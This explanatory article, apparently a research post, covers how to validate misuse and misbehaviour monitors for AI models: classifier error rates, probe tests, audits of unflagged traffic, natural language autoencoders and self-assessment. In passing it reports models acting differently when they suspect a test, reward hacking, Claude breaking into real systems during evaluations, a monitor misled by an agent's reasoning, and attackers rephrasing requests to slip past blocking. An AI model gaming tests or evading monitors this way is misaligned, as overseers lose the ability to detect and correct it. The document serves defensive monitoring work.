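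Anthropic defends the biology safeguards by pointing to how severe the harm could be. It also argues that harmful and beneficial research can look alike (making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen) and that sophisticated attackers exploit this similarity. Without the broad classifier, it would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. For cybersecurity, Anthropic adds that a safety margin makes minor jailbreaks less dangerous, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

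Blocking nearly all biology questions is easiest to justify if the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone, and harder to justify as a permanent policy. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, argues that if every new model had Fable's original biology restrictions, people could not ask about undergraduate coursework or their own health, and scientific progress would suffer. KIberblick similarly argues that overly strict cybersecurity filters push defenders towards other providers, while attackers already prefer models without such filters.

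The August update suggests that Anthropic could avoid many of the false alarms once it had time to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier. Anthropic verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement gives no detection rates for the old and new versions, so people outside the company can't tell how much protection the additional flags at launch provided.

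## How to validate a monitor before relying on it

The missing detection rates for Fable's biology classifier are part of a wider gap in the evidence about safeguards. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes existing tests as a patchwork of evidence that is often hard to connect to real decisions. The paper proposes a safety case, which is a complete argument that the safeguards keep the risk low. In its example, a developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses that estimate to model how much the AI assistant would help someone cause harm.

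An activation monitor can support such an argument only if its developers know what makes the score rise. The failures described so far suggest seven tests. The company should set the numerical limits for these tests before it sees any results, because otherwise it can always choose limits that the monitor meets.

| Test | Mistaken belief it can expose | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
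| 1. Write down the target and the action | Everyone means the same thing by "harmful" | Reviewers who apply the definition often disagree |
| 2. Build crossed test sets | The score follows harm alone | A change of subject, wording, tone or persona pushes many harmless texts over the threshold |
| 3. Compare with a word-count classifier and a text classifier | The probe detects more than vocabulary | The word-count classifier does as well, or the probe repeats its mistakes |
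| 4. Report errors by topic and user group | The average error rate applies to everyone | The plausible error rate for some group exceeds the limit |
| 5. Run the monitor in shadow | The test data resemble live traffic | The monitor flags far more traffic than the tests predicted |
| 6. Audit random unflagged cases | Few alarms mean little misuse | The audit finds too many misses, or is too small to support the company's claim |
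| 7. Repeat after every model update | Old results apply to the new model | The new version fails any of the other tests |

### Agree on the target and the action

The definition of what a monitor should detect has to specify whether it includes borderline cases, such as an honest penetration tester's request for an exploit. Acceptable error rates depend on what the company does when the monitor flags a request, so a company that switches from silently reviewing flagged requests to refusing them needs new limits.

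Before anyone trains a probe, two reviewers can test the definition by independently applying it to, say, 200 borderline exchanges. If they disagree about 40, at least one is wrong each time, so they average at least 20 errors each, or 10%. That is too many errors to tell whether a monitor's error rate on such cases is 1% or 5%, so the company should rewrite the definition. If the right answer depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who owns the code, the company should also change the target or gather other evidence.

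### Vary one property, then several

The crossed set in the explosives example varied only two properties. For a misuse monitor, developers should vary at least five: harm, subject, wording, emotional tone and the model's persona. They can then compare the effect of each of the other properties on the raw score with the effect of making a harmless request harmful, much as Klein did with restaurant reviews.

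Changing one property at a time can still miss a problem. Suppose a monitor flags raw scores above 0, and harmless requests have these average scores:

| Harmless request | Average raw score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subject, calm tone | −3 | No |
| Sensitive subject, calm tone | −1 | No |
| Ordinary subject, distressed tone | −1.5 | No |
| Sensitive subject, distressed tone | 0.5 | Yes |

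A frightened tone or a sensitive subject may not trigger an alarm alone, but the two together can trigger a false one. Effects can also combine to hide misuse. If the alarm threshold is 0, a harmful request normally scores +3, and a calm tone and a ghost persona each lower the score by 2, the monitor misses the request only when both are present.

Five properties with two versions each give 32 combinations. With 50 texts per combination, the developers need 1,600 texts, which is enough to estimate average changes in the score but not to estimate a flag rate below 1%. Several writers or language models should write texts for every combination, because otherwise a difference between writers could look like an effect of tone or subject. Reviewers should confirm that each edit changed only what it was meant to change.

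### Compare the probe with monitors that read text

Developers can check the test set with little compute by training a word-count classifier on the same examples as the probe. If the classifier and the probe both do well, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the result doesn't show whether the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

The texts that the word-count classifier gets wrong are more informative than overall accuracy. Suppose it misclassifies 200 of 2,000 test texts. If the probe classifies 170 of those 200 correctly, it must be using something other than word counts. If it makes the same mistake on 170 of them, it probably relies on mostly the same words, even if its overall accuracy is high.

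Comparing the probe with a text classifier shows how much detection the company gives up to save compute. Both monitors should have the same false positive rate on the same harmless traffic and access to the same instructions and earlier messages. A probe that does worse may still be useful as the first stage of a cascade. For example, it might catch only 80% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 98% at a rate of 5%. The higher rate would be acceptable if the second stage can process 5% of traffic. If no threshold catches enough attacks without flagging more traffic than the second stage can process, the company should use the text classifier.

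### Break down the errors

OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images has a separate section on demographic performance. A similar section would suit activation monitors, with results broken down by topic, language and occupation. Companies usually don't know users' occupations, but they could recruit biologists or security workers for tests, or ask people in verification programmes to take part.

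Rates measured on small groups are uncertain. If a monitor flags 12 of 400 harmless requests from biology students, the measured false positive rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the company's limit is 2%, it can't conclude that the monitor passes, and it should collect more requests before deciding.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, because some may look bad by chance. With 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the true rate (1 − 0.95^20). If a group fails, the company should retest it on new requests rather than average it back into the total.

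### Run it on live traffic without acting on it

In a shadow run, like Anthropic's month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the monitor's alarms have no effect on users. The developer compares the flag rate with the rate expected from earlier tests, and reviewers label a random sample of the alarms. If the expected rate was 0.1% and the actual rate is 1%, the test data probably lacked some common kind of harmless request, since real misuse is rarely frequent enough to explain the difference.

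For monitors of the model's own misbehaviour, test data may differ from live traffic because the model recognises tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a review of Anthropic's automated audits that used interpretability tools. According to the review, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A deception probe checked only on such transcripts might respond partly to signs of a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses evaluation awareness in connection with fixed tests, and describes monitoring and adversarial audits as further ways to measure alignment.

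A shadow run is useful only if its alarms are logged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors used Claude with an internal setting that disabled both blocking and the logging of alarms, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message the contractors sent, and staff read what it flagged. Such a search can find misuse, but it can't measure how much the screening model missed.

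A shadow run also doesn't show how attackers would adapt, because it never blocks them. To measure that, testers have to attack a version of the monitor that acts on its alarms. Outside groups can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

### Audit what the monitor did not flag

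To estimate how much misuse a monitor misses, reviewers have to read exchanges it did not flag. If a share m of those exchanges is harmful, the probability that a random sample of n contains no harmful one is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on m is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If reviewers audit 300 exchanges and find none harmful, the audit shows only that fewer than about 1 in 100 exchanges are harmful. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are harmful, a company needs about 300,000 clean exchanges, and its reviewers must judge every one correctly. At five minutes each, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

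Even an audit of that size is weak evidence when misuse is very rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million exchanges were harmful. A monitor that catches 90 of them leaves about one harmful exchange per million unflagged ones, compared with ten per million for a monitor that catches none. Finding no harm in 300,000 unflagged exchanges would therefore only just rule out the monitor that catches none.

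If reviewers miss some harmful exchanges, the company needs a larger sample. For example, if they recognise only 80% of harmful exchanges, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), so the company needs 375,000 exchanges to support the same claim. It can test the reviewers by mixing in known harmful exchanges. If they find 29 out of 29, their detection rate is probably above 90%, because reviewers with a rate of 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

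A company can find misses faster by reviewing exchanges that score just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers check 30,000 exchanges from the top 1% of unflagged scores and find none that are harmful. This suggests that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 exchanges in that band are harmful, so the band adds less than one harmful exchange per million overall. But attacks that barely affect the probe fall in the other 99%, so this sample doesn't include them.

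Anthropic ran into a similar limitation in 2026 when it looked for evaluations in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some reassurance, but a process that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude also did not review the 98% of transcripts that the scan left out.

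### Repeat the tests after every update

When the model changes, developers can immediately run the stored harmless prompts and crossed sets through the new version. They should reset the threshold before measuring detection, because restoring the false positive rate does not necessarily restore detection, as Shire and Kim found. A company can also run the old and new versions in shadow on the same traffic and review exchanges that only one of them flags.

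Changes outside the model's weights can also affect how well a monitor works, such as a new system prompt or a feature that adds files to the conversation. In its 2025 report on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expected the safeguards to become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapted to each other. A company therefore needs to repeat the tests at regular intervals, even if it has changed nothing.

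### Look at what scores highest

Test results show how a score changes but not always why. One simple way to find out why is to score a large collection of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses this method to interpret a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells tools for this kind of work, obtained the direction from simple, artificial code examples.

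One of the highest-scoring internet passages describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in a signal people could barely see. Neither passage is code, which supports the view that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, but both are about computers. The interpretation would be more convincing if passages about cheating at cards also scored high and passages about honest computer tests scored low.

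The highest-scoring texts can also make a monitor look better than it is. A misuse probe's top 100 texts might all be bomb-making instructions, while those just above the threshold are chemistry homework. Developers should also read a random selection of texts from near the threshold and check which tokens raised each score.

### Remove a direction

A more direct method is to remove one direction from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, the altered activation is

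h − (h·v)v

Removing a unit vector v from an activation h changes the raw score of a linear probe with weights w by −(h·v)(w·v), so developers can calculate the effect without running the model again. For example, if v is the "afraid" vector, a frightened user's message has a projection of 10 onto it, and w·v is 0.3, removing v lowers the score by 3. If this corrects many false alarms, fear, or something that shares its direction, was contributing to them.

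A language model may not normally rely on a probe's direction, even though steering can show that a large enough push along that direction changes the model's behaviour. In April 2026, an independent researcher proposed testing this with a "necessity check", which removes the direction while the model writes and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common.

Some directions that passed the steering test failed this check. On Gemma 2, the researcher subtracted the average activation without refusals from the average with refusals. Removing the resulting direction increased refusals by 3 percentage points, whereas removing the direction of a trained linear probe reduced them. On Llama 3, the results for sycophancy were reversed, so neither method was reliably better. The researcher attributes the Gemma failure to other differences between the groups, such as formality or sentence length,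 that also affected the averages. When the researcher corrected the direction for the largest source of variation within the groups, removing it reduced refusals by 17 percentage points.

The check covers only linear directions, later layers may restore information that the researcher has removed, and the experiments involved only two behaviours in a few open models. Failing the check is a warning mainly for probes meant to detect a state that drives the model's behaviour, since a misuse probe can work even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. Passing isn't enough to validate either kind of probe, because a direction that affects behaviour can still contain a proxy that causes false alarms.

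### Put activations into words

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., May 2026) use two language models to translate an activation into several short passages of text. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. If the description captures most of what the activation encodes, the reconstruction should be close to the original.

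Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers make both models from copies of the model they want to study. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
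3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstruction is close. The reconstructor trains at the same time to reduce its error.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The summaries alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

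This objective doesn't require a description to be true, so the researchers tested the descriptions in other ways. On five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, although on one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. They also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

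In another experiment, Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of Claude's activations to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered Claude with the difference. This worked about half the time, with Claude rhyming on "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the description contained something Claude used.

The system also detected signs that Claude suspected a test but had not written this down. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. The system also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, which is a more likely explanation for the flags than Claude's belief about its own situation.

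The verbalizer's descriptions of activations contain many false statements, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only statements about the text, and they have no comparable way to verify statements about what Claude believes. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may also infer things from an activation that Claude never inferred.

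A description of a whole activation can explain 80% of the variance and still omit everything a linear probe responds to, because the probe uses one direction among thousands, and that direction may account for very little of the variance. Developers could adapt the rhyme experiment to test for this. They would edit one part of a description, such as "a virology student", reconstruct an activation from each version, and calculate how much the probe's score changes. They should then confirm the result by editing the actual prompt, because the reconstructor also makes mistakes.

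The method takes too much computation to use on all traffic, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to process every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It is better suited to investigating the few tokens that triggered an unexpected alarm.

### Ask the model to assess the conversation

A second monitor can help find misuse that a probe overlooks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the software adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This needs little extra computation because the model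 has already processed the conversation. A Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase below 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier missed a kind of misuse, conversations containing it would count as false positives when self-assessment flagged them and as correct negatives when it didn't.

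The training also depends on another model's judgement. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned from assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it partly for matching that model's priority scores. Self-assessment did generalise beyond its examples, still catching more than 80% of fraud cases when the researchers removed all examples of financial fraud from the training data. Larger models also did much better, with the share caught rising from about 16% to 96% across four sizes at the same false positive rate.

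The strongest evidence that self-assessment adds something comes from live use, where Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 describes a case in which self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Developers can validate a probe by reviewing conversations that self-assessment flags and the probe does not.

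The monitor was less effective at stopping attacks as they happened. When Anthropic used it to block requests in real time in a test, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which requests it blocked and rephrase them. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and looks for organisations with repeated high-priority flags.

### Why agreement can be misleading

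If a probe and self-assessment both rate a conversation as harmless, the two results may not be independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that the model reviewing the conversation has the same weights as the model that answered. A jailbreak that got Claude to help might also lead it to judge the exchange harmless. A probe on the same model might fail too, if the jailbreak suppresses the activation pattern that both monitors rely on.

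A separate model can make the same mistake if it reads the first model's justification. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a monitor that apparently accepted an agent's reasoning. It flagged 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

A second monitor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and two monitors each catch 90% of harmful conversations and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 45% of the conversations that both flag are harmful, and both miss 1% of harmful conversations. If the second monitor always flags the same conversations as the first, those figures are 0.9% and 10%, the same as with one monitor.

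Monitors on different models can also share errors if they learned from the same labels or the same written policy. Two monitors on one model may still make different errors, because a probe and a written self-assessment use the model's activations differently. Developers can measure the overlap on labelled attacks. Suppose a probe misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If self-assessment catches 90 of those 100, it adds a lot of coverage. If it catches only 20, agreement between the two monitors is weak evidence that a conversation is safe. This test covers only attacks that someone has already recognised, so the company still needs careful human review of a random sample of conversations that neither monitor flagged.
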